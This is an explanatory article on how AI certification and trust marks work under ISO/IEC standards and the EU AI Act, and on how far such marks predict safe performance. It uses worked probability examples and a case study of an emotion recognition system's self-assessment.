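# Certification and trust marks for AI systems: how they work and whether they predict safe performance

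## What is assessed, who assesses it, and what a mark claims

Conformity assessment checks whether a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Most people know it from the small marks on plugs, toys and medical devices. A company that develops or sells an AI system can now pay an outside body to examine the system, or how the company runs its AI work, and can show the resulting certificate to customers and regulators. EU law also extends the CE marking to some AI systems. With this marking, a provider declares that its product meets the EU laws that require the mark.

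Such a mark literally means that someone checked something against written requirements and judged that it met them. A buyer would like to read it more broadly, as "this system is safe to use". How far the mark supports that reading is a question of evidence, and asking it properly requires knowing who did the checking, what they looked at, and what the requirements were.

### Who does the assessing

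The field takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 17000, a joint standard from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The standard defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation (ISO, 2020). The requirement does not have to be demanding. It can be an exact measured limit or as loose as "fit for intended purpose".

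If a company that sells software for screening job applications has its own engineers check the tool, or brings in a consultant who works under its control, that is first-party assessment. If a bank considering buying the tool sends its own people to check it, that is second-party assessment, because the bank has a user's interest in the result. Third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the tool. An assessor who is satisfied issues a statement, which ISO calls a declaration if it comes from the vendor and a certification if it comes from a third party. ISO adds that neither is by itself a legal guarantee.

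Independence here means freedom from the vendor's control, although the company being assessed normally hires and pays the certifier.

The UK's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies, and third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of it, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

### The chain behind a certificate

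Certification begins with a standard, the document that contains the requirements. ISO writes many standards but certifies nobody, according to its *Conformity assessment* page. A scheme owner, which may be a government, a trade association or a certifier, then sets rules for what the scheme covers, which requirements apply, and how assessors check them. A certifier applies those rules to a particular vendor. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent.

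Accreditation bodies that belong to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) evaluate one another against a common standard, ISO/IEC 17011, so that a regulator in one country can accept a certificate issued in another. On 1 January 2026, the organisation replaced two predecessors, one for laboratories and one for certifiers.

BSI, a British certifier, says on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has accredited it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. Such certifiers have extra requirements to meet, which CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), a draft European standard, describes as supporting their competence, consistency and reliability. UKAS assesses BSI, not AI products such as hiring tools, so "accredited" describes the certifier.

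Some certificates lack part of this chain. ISO's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early working draft of guidance for AI schemes, lists three ways for a certifier or laboratory to show its competence: accreditation, membership of a group whose members assess each other, or its own declaration. So "certified" does not necessarily mean "certified by an accredited body", and a buyer has to check which applies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that firms are also unsure which assessors to hire.

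Most of the information in a certificate is lost when it is reduced to a mark, because a logo at the foot of a web page has no room for the certificate's scope. The ISO draft suggests that a certificate for an AI system should identify the system, its intended users and uses, the uses it is not intended for, and the dates of issue and expiry. These details, together with the activities and sites that the assessor covered, make up the scope.

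### What the assessor examines

Vendors mostly buy four kinds of assessment, each of which examines something different. The last column gives the standard that the assessor must meet.

| Activity | What the assessor examines | In the case of the hiring tool | Standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certification | An organisation's policies, roles and procedures | Whether the vendor has rules for finding and correcting bias, and follows them | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
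| Product certification | A product, process or service, by tests, inspection or design review | Whether a named version of the tool meets set limits on error and bias | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Laboratory testing | One or more characteristics, by a fixed procedure | How the tool scores a prepared set of applications | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | An item, against detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, general ones | How an employer has set the tool up: the cut-off score, the human review | ISO/IEC 17020 |

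Product certificates are often based on testing and inspection, but a client can also buy either one alone. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026), a summary of the new inspection standard by the Australian accreditation body NATA, explains that inspection can take place at any stage in an item's life, including design.

ISO (2025), in a draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, its guide to assessment schemes, notes that a laboratory's pass or fail concerns only the items it tested, whereas a certificate can cover the whole object, including parts that nobody sampled. Such a certificate relies on an inference from the tested items to the rest. What a certificate covers depends on the type of scheme. In the simplest type, the certifier examines a sample and certifies the design. The certificate does not cover items the factory makes afterwards, though the manufacturer may use it as a basis for declaring that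 they conform. Other types add surveillance, in which the certifier keeps taking samples from the factory or the shops, or keeps auditing the production process.

This works well enough for steel bolts, because each bolt is very like the last. An AI vendor, however, can change the behaviour of every copy of a product overnight with an update. In 2024, the AI guidance's drafters left a note at the clause on patches and updates that begins "Not sure how to tackle this", followed by the question of how large a change can be before the certified system counts as a different one. The guidance has since become a formal draft, and its comment period ends on 3 November 2026 (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026). ISO/IEC 42007 also does not define how to describe an AI system for assessment, according to a proposal that BSI has published for a companion standard. The companion was still at the proposal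 stage in July (ISO, 2026).

Experts also disagree about whether the organisation is the right thing to assess. *ISO management system vs conformity assessment standards*, from the American standards institute ANSI, says that meeting a management-system standard can assure outsiders that an organisation's goals are appropriate and that it will achieve them. Some experts who commented on the 2024 ISO draft disagreed. They objected that under such a standard the organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and that both may fall short of what other people would accept. They wanted assessors to concentrate on the AI system, while others thought the strongest arrangement was to certify both the organisation and the system. The objection applies especially to the claim that the goals are appropriate, because an auditor can establish that a vendor pursues its stated goal for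 bias in an orderly way even when that goal is a poor one.

### Process, test and outcome evidence

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool has a written bias policy. The policy names a responsible manager, requires a check before each release and sets out a procedure for complaints. An auditor reads it, interviews staff, checks some records and finds that staff follow the policy. This finding is process evidence, meaning evidence that an organisation has certain procedures and follows them.

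Suppose a laboratory gives the tool several thousand applications, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, and finds that the rates at which it shortlists men and women differ by less than a set limit. This is test evidence, which concerns the tool itself under conditions the laboratory chose.

Outcome evidence, by contrast, would show that equally qualified applicants had equal chances over a year of real hiring at the employers who use the tool.

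Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. The vendor may follow its policy but run a release check too crude to find the bias. The tool may pass the laboratory's test but produce biased outcomes for an employer who sets a much higher cut-off score, draws applicants from a different population, or lets recruiters overrule the ranking. Conversely, a small vendor with no written policy may have built a fair tool. Real audits do not always fit one category. New York City's Local Law 144, which Faveri and colleagues describe, forbids employers to use automated tools in employment decisions without a recent independent bias audit. An auditor who runs invented applicants through such a tool produces test evidence. Using the records of real applicants comes closer to measuring outcomes, but still falls short if the records show the tool's score and not who got the job.

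The phrase "outcome-based" causes confusion because it can refer to test results as well as real-world effects. ISO's draft guide recommends writing requirements in terms of "results or outcomes, together with limiting values and tolerances", where an outcome is a measurable result, as opposed to a prescribed method of reaching it. For example, "Shortlisting rates differ by no more than five percentage points" is an outcome-based requirement that a laboratory can check on a prepared data set, without real applicants. Schemes described as outcome-based often rest on test evidence because a vendor wants its certificate before it sells the product, when there are no real-world outcomes to examine. The draft covers real-world effects as part of maintaining the scheme. The owner should review from time to time whether the intended benefits are appearing, and may choose to measure the scheme's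 impact, but neither is a condition for issuing a certificate to a particular vendor.

### What it means for a mark to predict safety

Process and test evidence can still be a good guide to outcomes, even when what is checked is quite remote from them. Its value depends on whether it separates systems that will turn out safe from systems that will not.

Suppose vendors apply to certify 1,000 hiring tools, of which 700 are safe, meaning they treat applicants fairly in use, and 300 are not. A lenient check passes 90% of the safe tools and 60% of the unsafe ones. It certifies 630 safe tools and 180 unsafe ones, so about 78% of certified tools are safe. A stricter check also passes 90% of the safe tools but only 15% of the unsafe ones. It certifies 630 safe tools and 45 unsafe ones, so about 93% of certified tools are safe.

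| Check | Safe tools certified | Unsafe tools certified | Share safe, with certificate | Share safe, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of safe, 60% of unsafe | 630 | 180 | 78% | 37% |
| Passes 90% of safe, 15% of unsafe | 630 | 45 | 93% | 22% |
| Passes 90% of both | 630 | 270 | 70% | 70% |

A buyer who picks a tool at random has a 70% chance of getting a safe one. Picking a tool with the lenient certificate raises that chance by 8 percentage points, and picking one with the strict certificate raises it by 23. A check that passes safe and unsafe tools at the same rate does not raise it at all, regardless of how much paperwork it requires. All three checks pass the same share of safe tools, so they differ only in how often they pass unsafe ones.

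Before any check, the odds that a tool is safe are 700 to 300, or about 2.33 to 1. A certificate multiplies those odds by the pass rate for safe tools divided by the pass rate for unsafe ones. That factor is 90/60, or 1.5, for the lenient check, which raises the odds to 3.5 to 1. It is 90/15, or 6, for the strict check, which raises them to 14 to 1.

The starting odds that a tool is safe matter as much as the factor. If only 200 of the 1,000 tools were safe, the strict check would certify 180 safe tools and 120 unsafe ones, so two in five certified tools would be unsafe. In a market where nearly everything is safe, products with even a useless mark will have an excellent record. The fact that most certified systems have caused no trouble is therefore weak evidence for a mark unless we also know how the uncertified systems did.

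The figures 60% and 15% are invented. Real ones are hard to estimate because a researcher has to learn which systems proved unsafe in use, including systems that failed the check or never went through it. An audit of policies may well resemble the lenient check and a laboratory test the strict one, since any vendor can write a policy, but this is a guess about pass rates. A test that vendors can rehearse for could be lenient too.

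### Selection and treatment

In the example, every vendor applied, so only the check separated safe tools from unsafe ones. In practice, vendors of safe tools are often more likely to apply. Suppose a voluntary certificate goes to anyone who applies and pays, with no effective check. Vendors of 600 of the 700 safe tools apply, because their records are in order and applying takes them little work. Vendors of only 150 of the 300 unsafe tools apply. Of the 750 certified tools, 80% are safe, compared with 40% of the rest. The mark predicts safety fairly well, even though certification made no tool safer. This is a selection effect, in which certified organisations perform better because better organisations are more likely to seek certification.

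Certification has a treatment effect when it itself makes an organisation perform better. For example, a vendor preparing for an audit might run its first proper bias test, find a fault and fix it.

A buyer choosing between two tools this afternoon may reasonably not care which effect is at work. 80% is better than 40% for either reason, and the sum of the two effects is what the buyer gets. (This holds only while the same sort of vendor keeps applying. If large customers begin to insist on the certificate, the vendors who used to stay away will turn up, and the mark will lose some of its meaning.)

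A regulator who is considering making the certificate compulsory needs different information, namely the treatment effect and the rate at which the check passes unsafe systems. Comparing marked with unmarked systems on a single date reveals neither. If the advantage was all selection, compulsion would put the mark on all 1,000 tools, 70% of them would still be safe, and vendors would have a new bill to pay. If preparing for certification led the vendors of 100 unsafe tools to repair them, 800 tools would be safe instead of 700, and the regulator could weigh that gain against the cost. A compulsory check can also help by keeping failures off the market, provided it really fails unsafe tools. The strict check above would shut out 255 of the 300 unsafe tools, along with 70 safe ones. Separating the treatment effect from selection requires other evidence, such as records of the same firms before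 and after certification, or a setting in which chance decides who gets certified.

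## The European Union's route to the CE marking

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, declare this in writing and attach the CE marking. Tools that screen job applications are high-risk, so the vendor in the earlier examples will have to take these steps.

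The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them. Its text is in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For hiring tools and other systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

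The lawmakers gave their reasons for changing the date in the preamble, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces. The technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were all late. The lawmakers thought keeping the old date risked raising companies' costs more than was justified.

Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the preamble, a provider that has sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same type and model without any certification. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For some years, then, a high-risk system with no CE marking may be legal, and comparing marked with unmarked systems in that period will also mean comparing newer designs with older ones.

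### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. It can also be high-risk if it is a product that needs third-party assessment under one of the safety laws in Annex I, or is a safety component of such a product. Under the 2026 amendments, AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

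The provider decides whether its own system is high-risk. Article 6(3) lets it treat a system in one of the eight areas as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts applications by file format might qualify, but a tool that ranks applicants would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but it doesn't need outside approval first. Some systems will therefore lack the marking because their providers judged, rightly or wrongly, that they were not high-risk.

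### The evidence behind each requirement

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the AI system. Article 17 requires a quality management system, and Article 72 requires monitoring after the sale.

| Requirement | What the provider must have | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | A continuing process for finding and reducing risks, with tests against thresholds fixed in advance | Process and test |
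| Data governance (Art. 10) | Suitable data, and practices for choosing it, preparing it and checking it for bias | Mostly process |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | A file describing the system, its development and its tests | A record of the other evidence |
| Logging (Art. 12) | Automatic records of events while the system runs | A design feature that can later help supply outcome evidence |
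| Instructions (Art. 13) | Information for users, including tested accuracy and known limits | A report of test evidence |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Controls that let a person understand, override and stop the system | A design feature |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Art. 15) | An "appropriate" level of each | Test |
| Quality management (Art. 17) | Written policies, procedures and responsibilities | Process |
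| Post-market monitoring (Art. 72) | A plan before the sale, then data on performance in use | Process at first, outcome later |

The documentation is central because it is what an assessor reads. Annex IV lists its contents, which include the design choices, the origin of the training data, the human oversight measures, test reports signed and dated by the responsible people, and the plan for post-market monitoring. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years. Since the 2026 amendments, small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

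The Act therefore requires a good deal of test evidence, so a vendor with only well-written policies should fail. It does not require evidence of outcomes before the sale.

### Accuracy without a pass mark

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, where robustness means roughly that the system keeps working when inputs are faulty or conditions change. The Act does not set a figure for either. Under Article 9, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds that suit its intended purpose, but the provider chooses them. Article 15 also requires the provider to state the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions.

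Leaving the number out makes sense because no single figure could suit all eight areas. A 5% error rate might be excellent in a tool that predicts which students will drop out and disastrous in one that dispatches ambulances. Figures for specific uses would have to come from standards, but none of the standards with legal force under the Act contains one. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, but this does not set a minimum accuracy.

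Two hiring tools could then carry the same marking even if one makes twice as many errors as the other, as long as each meets the threshold its own vendor called appropriate. In the earlier arithmetic, the rate at which the check passes unsafe tools therefore depends partly on the thresholds vendors set for themselves. An authority could later challenge a threshold as too low, but it would have to argue over what "appropriate" means, with no number to cite. A buyer will learn more from the accuracy figure in the instructions than from the marking, if the vendor tested the tool on applicants like the buyer's own.

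### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into detailed requirements. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities start by assuming that it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The presumption applies only once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. Before that, the European Commission checks whether the standard reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

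Only one standard has got that far. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for a set of standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

The finished standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. The two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, so the presumption of conformity now applies. BSI both publishes the standard and certifies companies. Its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with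 EU AI Act launches* (2026), dated 23 July, described the British edition as already "providing presumption of conformity", twelve weeks before the presumption took effect.

The presumption is also narrower than that announcement suggests. It covers the provider's duty under Article 17 to have a quality management system, not whether any particular AI system is accurate or robust enough. BSI (2026) itself is more exact in its webinar slides, where it calls the standard "the Article 17 map" and compares Article 17 with two older management standards, ISO 9001 for quality in general and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. Neither covers a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with the authorities, so a company with either certificate still has work to do for Article 17.

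An auditor who checks a vendor against EN 18286 gathers evidence about the vendor's processes. The standards that could define "appropriate" accuracy are still being developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a late-November request that the Commission make this work more open. Openness matters here because whoever writes the standards will decide much of what the Act requires in practice.

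### Internal control or a notified body

The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. Under internal control, which Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* sets out, the provider assesses itself. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, uses its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. Annex VI does not require new tests, so the assessment relies on those the provider has already run and documented.

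Under Annex VII, a notified body examines both the quality management system and the documentation.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The provider | A body that a member state has designated |
| Quality management system | The provider verifies it | The notified body approves it and audits it periodically |
| Documentation | The provider examines it | The notified body examines it, with access to data sets where necessary |
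| Tests | The provider's own | The provider's own, plus any that the notified body requires or runs |
| Access to the trained model | The provider has it already | Only if other means have proved insufficient |
| Result | A declaration by the provider | A certificate, followed by a declaration by the provider |
| Expiry | None | At most four years for Annex III systems and five for products, renewable after reassessment |

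The notified body must test the system itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. Otherwise, the certificate can rest entirely on tests that the provider designed and ran. By reading the provider's test reports carefully, the notified body will catch some faults, such as a test set with hardly any older applicants, but faults that the tests were too crude to detect are harder to catch. Periodic audits help only if the auditors look at the right thing. In an earlier scandal, a notified body had approved the quality system of a company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

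Article 43 sets out which procedure each provider uses. Providers of systems in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring, credit and policing, use internal control, without a notified body (Springlex, 2024). Only biometric systems can require a notified body. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*, their providers may choose between the two procedures only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. A provider that has applied them only in part, or has none to apply, must use a notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority and Annex VII applies, the market surveillance authority, a public regulator, acts as the notified body.

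Completing the standards will reduce the amount of third-party assessment. EN 18286 covers quality management but none of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so if the rules applied today, every biometric system would need outside assessment. When the remaining standards arrive, providers that follow them will be able to assess their own systems.

The CE mark legally required for the hiring tool is a first-party declaration, though most buyers probably associate it with an official inspection. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited third-party assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety and they thought the risks here were different enough. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to the other areas.

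Providers that assess their own systems can still be fined for breaking their obligations. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. The deterrent effect depends on whether an authority ever examines the provider's documentation. For most hiring tools, the first outsider to read it may be an investigator responding to a complaint.

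The 2026 amendments also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for any required third-party assessment of high-risk systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI within very large online platforms. The Commission must hand the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them.

### AI inside products that the EU already regulates

EU device law already requires a notified body to assess most software that looks for tumours in X-rays. Under the amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the manufacturer follows that procedure, with the Act's requirements added to it, instead of a separate one. The assessment now explicitly includes the quality management system as well as the documentation. If a system belongs to a product regulated this way and also falls in one of the eight areas of Annex III, the product procedure applies.

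Some product laws, such as the one for toys, allow a manufacturer to assess its own products if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amendments, manufacturers keep that option, and adding AI does not by itself require them to hire a notified body. But they may use the option only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements, so they cannot use it until those exist.

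Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, aircraft and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery. Lawmakers instead write corresponding requirements into each sector's own rules. The Commission must do this for machinery in time for the requirements to apply by 2 August 2028. It must also specify by 2 August 2027 where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that particular AI requirements can be limited for those products. A manufacturer of X-ray software may therefore not know exactly which requirements it must meet until a year before they apply.

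An AI medical device on sale today may well carry a CE marking, but that marking refers to medical device law and other laws now in force. It is not evidence that anyone has assessed the device against the AI Act.

### How ready the assessors are

An assessor that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own member state. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They can object within two weeks if the file contains an accreditation certificate, or within two months if it relies on other documents.

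BSI and DEKRA, a German testing company, announced accreditations in March 2026. Accreditation strengthens an assessor's application for designation and shortens the wait for objections, but only a designated body can issue certificates under Annex VII. A buyer who reads that a certifier is "accredited for AI" still has to check whether any member state has designated it, and for what.

A new Annex XIV sets out what a body can be designated to assess, sorted by product law, type of biometric system and underlying technology. For example, a body designated for machine learning in medical devices could not use that designation to certify emotion recognition.

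The lawmakers knew there might be too few notified bodies. They let bodies that already assess medical devices and similar products submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and the product law, where the product law allows it. They also let bodies designated under product law temporarily assess AI if authorities have already checked them against certain requirements, including independence and technical competence.

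Those bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends at about the same time. The AI rules for products begin six months later, on 2 August 2028. A manufacturer cannot safely assume that the body that certifies its devices now will be able to certify the AI in them when those rules begin, and a body that applies in the last week of January leaves little time for delays.

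The shortage would affect biometric systems first, because their deadline comes eight months earlier and, without standards, their vendors must use a notified body. Hiring tools would not be affected, since their vendors don't need one.

### Declaration, marking and registration

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system, lists the standards applied and, where relevant, names the notified body and its certificate. The provider must sign the declaration even when a notified body has issued a certificate, and by signing takes responsibility for compliance.

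The provider then attaches the CE marking. For software this can be a digital mark, as long as users can easily find it in the interface or through a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part, its four-digit identification number must follow the letters. This is a useful thing for a buyer to know, because a hiring tool marked under internal control will carry no such number. (On a product that several laws cover, the number may relate to one of the other laws.)

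Finally, for systems in the eight areas of Annex III, the provider registers itself and the system in an EU database before the sale, although operators of critical infrastructure register nationally and the entries for policing and migration are not public. A public entry will include the system's intended purpose, the declaration, any notified body's certificate with its expiry date, and for most systems the instructions for use. Since the instructions must contain the accuracy figures, a researcher could eventually compare vendors' accuracy claims across a whole market. The entry does not have to include results from use.

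### After the sale: monitoring and modification

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life and to check that it still meets the requirements. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring evidence of outcomes. The provider collects the data after the CE marking is on the product, and Article 72 does not oblige it to publish them. Before the sale, an assessor can see only the plan for collecting the data. The amendments dropped the provision for a compulsory template for this plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

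A vendor of hiring tools will often lack the most important data. It can log how its tool scored each applicant, but the employer knows who was hired, and there may be no one who knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. A careful plan would include a way for employers to share their data with the vendor.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The consolidated text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines these to include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A tool that unlawfully discriminates against women would therefore cause a serious incident, but the provider could report it only if someone noticed the discrimination.

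A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. It is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the hiring vendor starts to sell its tool for deciding whom to dismiss, the purpose has changed and the vendor must assess the tool again. Continued learning from new job applications is not a substantial modification if it stays within limits that the vendor described in the original file.

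This is the EU's answer to the ISO drafters' question about updates. It works well for changes of purpose. If an ordinary update makes the tool slightly less accurate, compliance again depends on whether its accuracy is still "appropriate" under Article 15, and the vendor chose the threshold for that. Under internal control, the vendor also decides whether the update crossed the threshold. Under Annex VII, the vendor must tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment.

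### A facial emotion recognition system assesses well, with exceptions

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, carried out a self-assessment, from start to finish, of the software behind RIOT, an art installation that uses a webcam to read viewers' faces and changes its film according to their emotions. Emotion recognition is high-risk under Annex III, and the Act bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical and safety uses. Harmonised standards were missing, so they used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. They assessed two, reliability and fairness, and had no time for others that also carried medium risk.

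Nobody maintained the original software any more, so the team rebuilt it as a baseline. The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 53.88% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This looked acceptable in the documentation, but testing showed that the model's average confidence was only about 27%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spread probability across the four emotions, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is 1.386. The model was giving nearly equal probability to every emotion and picking whichever came out slightly ahead. The training data had no labels for age, sex or race, so the team could not assess fairness.

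They built a larger model, added a third set of photographs, used software to label the faces by demographic group, and repeated the assessment. The new model passed on both dimensions, with accuracy of 68.19%, above the study's own minimum of 60%, and confidence that had risen to 78.7%.

The evidence for some of that improvement is weaker than it looks. The team tested the two models on different collections of photographs, so the 14-point gain in accuracy may be partly due to easier pictures. Higher confidence is also an improvement only if it matches accuracy. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all answers, the new model's confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy, whereas the old model's was far lower than its accuracy. A fairer test would have measured how often the model is right when its confidence is 80%.

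The fairness result shows how much depends on the assessor's judgement. Accuracy differed by 3.56 percentage points between women and men and by at most 7.85 points between racial groups, and Autischer and colleagues judged both gaps acceptable. Accuracy was 45.61% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for those under 70. The figure for the older group was lower than the old model's overall score and well below the 60% minimum. Autischer and colleagues still passed the system on fairness, because the team could find no more training photographs of old people and the installation was not mainly for them. They state that the gap would need fixing before certification for other settings.

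The catalogue's questions prompted changes that improved the system. This is an example of a treatment effect, but it comes from one system with no comparison group, and the developers were also the assessors. The exercise also suggests a weakness in Annex VI, because a provider who only reads through existing documentation could have missed the 27% confidence figure, which was overlooked in the earlier paperwork.

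Autischer and colleagues note that their result does not show compliance with the AI Act, because the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard and they did not follow the legal procedure. Self-assessment would also not have been enough, because emotion recognition is a biometric use and the necessary standards or common specifications do not exist yet. Until they do, a provider that wants to market such a system under the new rules will have to take it to a notified body.

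## Certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without waiting for the EU's rules. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, and certifiers have since audited companies as large as Microsoft and Amazon against it. Certification is voluntary and open to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. The certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work. In the EU, it does not give the presumption of conformity that comes with EN 18286.

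### What the standard requires

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool applies for certification. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), requires the vendor to first establish what its systems are for, which laws apply, and what the people with a stake in them need. The vendor must then define and document the scope, which is the part of its business that the management system will cover. Top management must adopt an AI policy, provide resources and make someone responsible for keeping to the standard.

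The vendor also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It identifies what could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and consequences for itself, individuals and society, and compares the result with those criteria. A separate impact assessment covers how the tool's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. Applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects belong in that assessment, although they are not the vendor's customers and may never learn that software turned them down.

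To deal with the risks, the vendor chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk or keep it in check. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, counts 38 reference controls under nine objectives in Annex A of the standard, covering areas such as data management and the life cycle of AI systems. The vendor compares its controls with this list and may omit listed controls or add others. Its statement of applicability names the necessary controls and gives reasons for each inclusion and exclusion. The vendor may exclude a control because its own risk assessment found it unnecessary, so a risk missed in the assessment can also go uncontrolled. A designated manager must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

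According to a note to the standard's definition of a control, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The later clauses therefore require the vendor to monitor its AI work, audit itself and have top management review the results regularly. If the vendor finds that it has not met a requirement, it must deal with both the failure and its cause.

### From application to renewal

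Once the vendor has all this running, it hires a certifier. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes a two-stage audit. Tamura and Sigman both work for Schellman, the certifier that audited Amazon's cloud business (AWS) and the AI developer Anthropic.

In stage 1 the auditor mostly reads documents, including the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risk and impact, and the statement of applicability. The auditor might notice that the hiring vendor's impact assessment covers employers at length but hardly mentions applicants. That is an area of concern, and the vendor has until stage 2 to fix it.

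In stage 2 the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and looks at records to check whether the vendor does what its documents describe. Suppose the vendor's rules require a bias check before each release. The auditor picks six of last year's thirty releases and asks for the reports. Five of the releases have a report, but the sixth went out without a check because a customer was in a hurry.

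The missing report is a nonconformity, an unmet requirement. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, distinguishes major nonconformities from minor ones. One skipped check is probably minor, in which case the certifier can issue the certificate once it has accepted the vendor's plan to correct it. If the vendor had never run the checks, the nonconformity would be major, and the certifier would have to verify the correction before issuing the certificate.

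The certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 with American and EU frameworks. Surveillance audits cover only a sample of the controls. The vendor needs another full audit to renew the certificate.

Certifiers must set the length of an audit by the rules in a compulsory annex to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), the standard for certifiers, better known as ISO/IEC 42006. Another annex gives worked examples of the calculation. The number of audit days depends on the size, complexity and maturity of the management system and on the organisation's experience with other standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* from AIQI Consortium, which works on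 quality infrastructure for AI. The consortium adds that applicants need substantial time to prepare. There seems to be no independent estimate of what certification costs.

Large companies tend to announce clean results. AWS reported no findings from its first surveillance audit, in November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, auditors of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, recorded no nonconformities for the second audit in a row. A clean result could mean that a company manages its AI work very well, or that the audit was easy to pass. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how often certifiers find nonconformities in other audits and how many applicants they turn away.

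### What the auditor does not test

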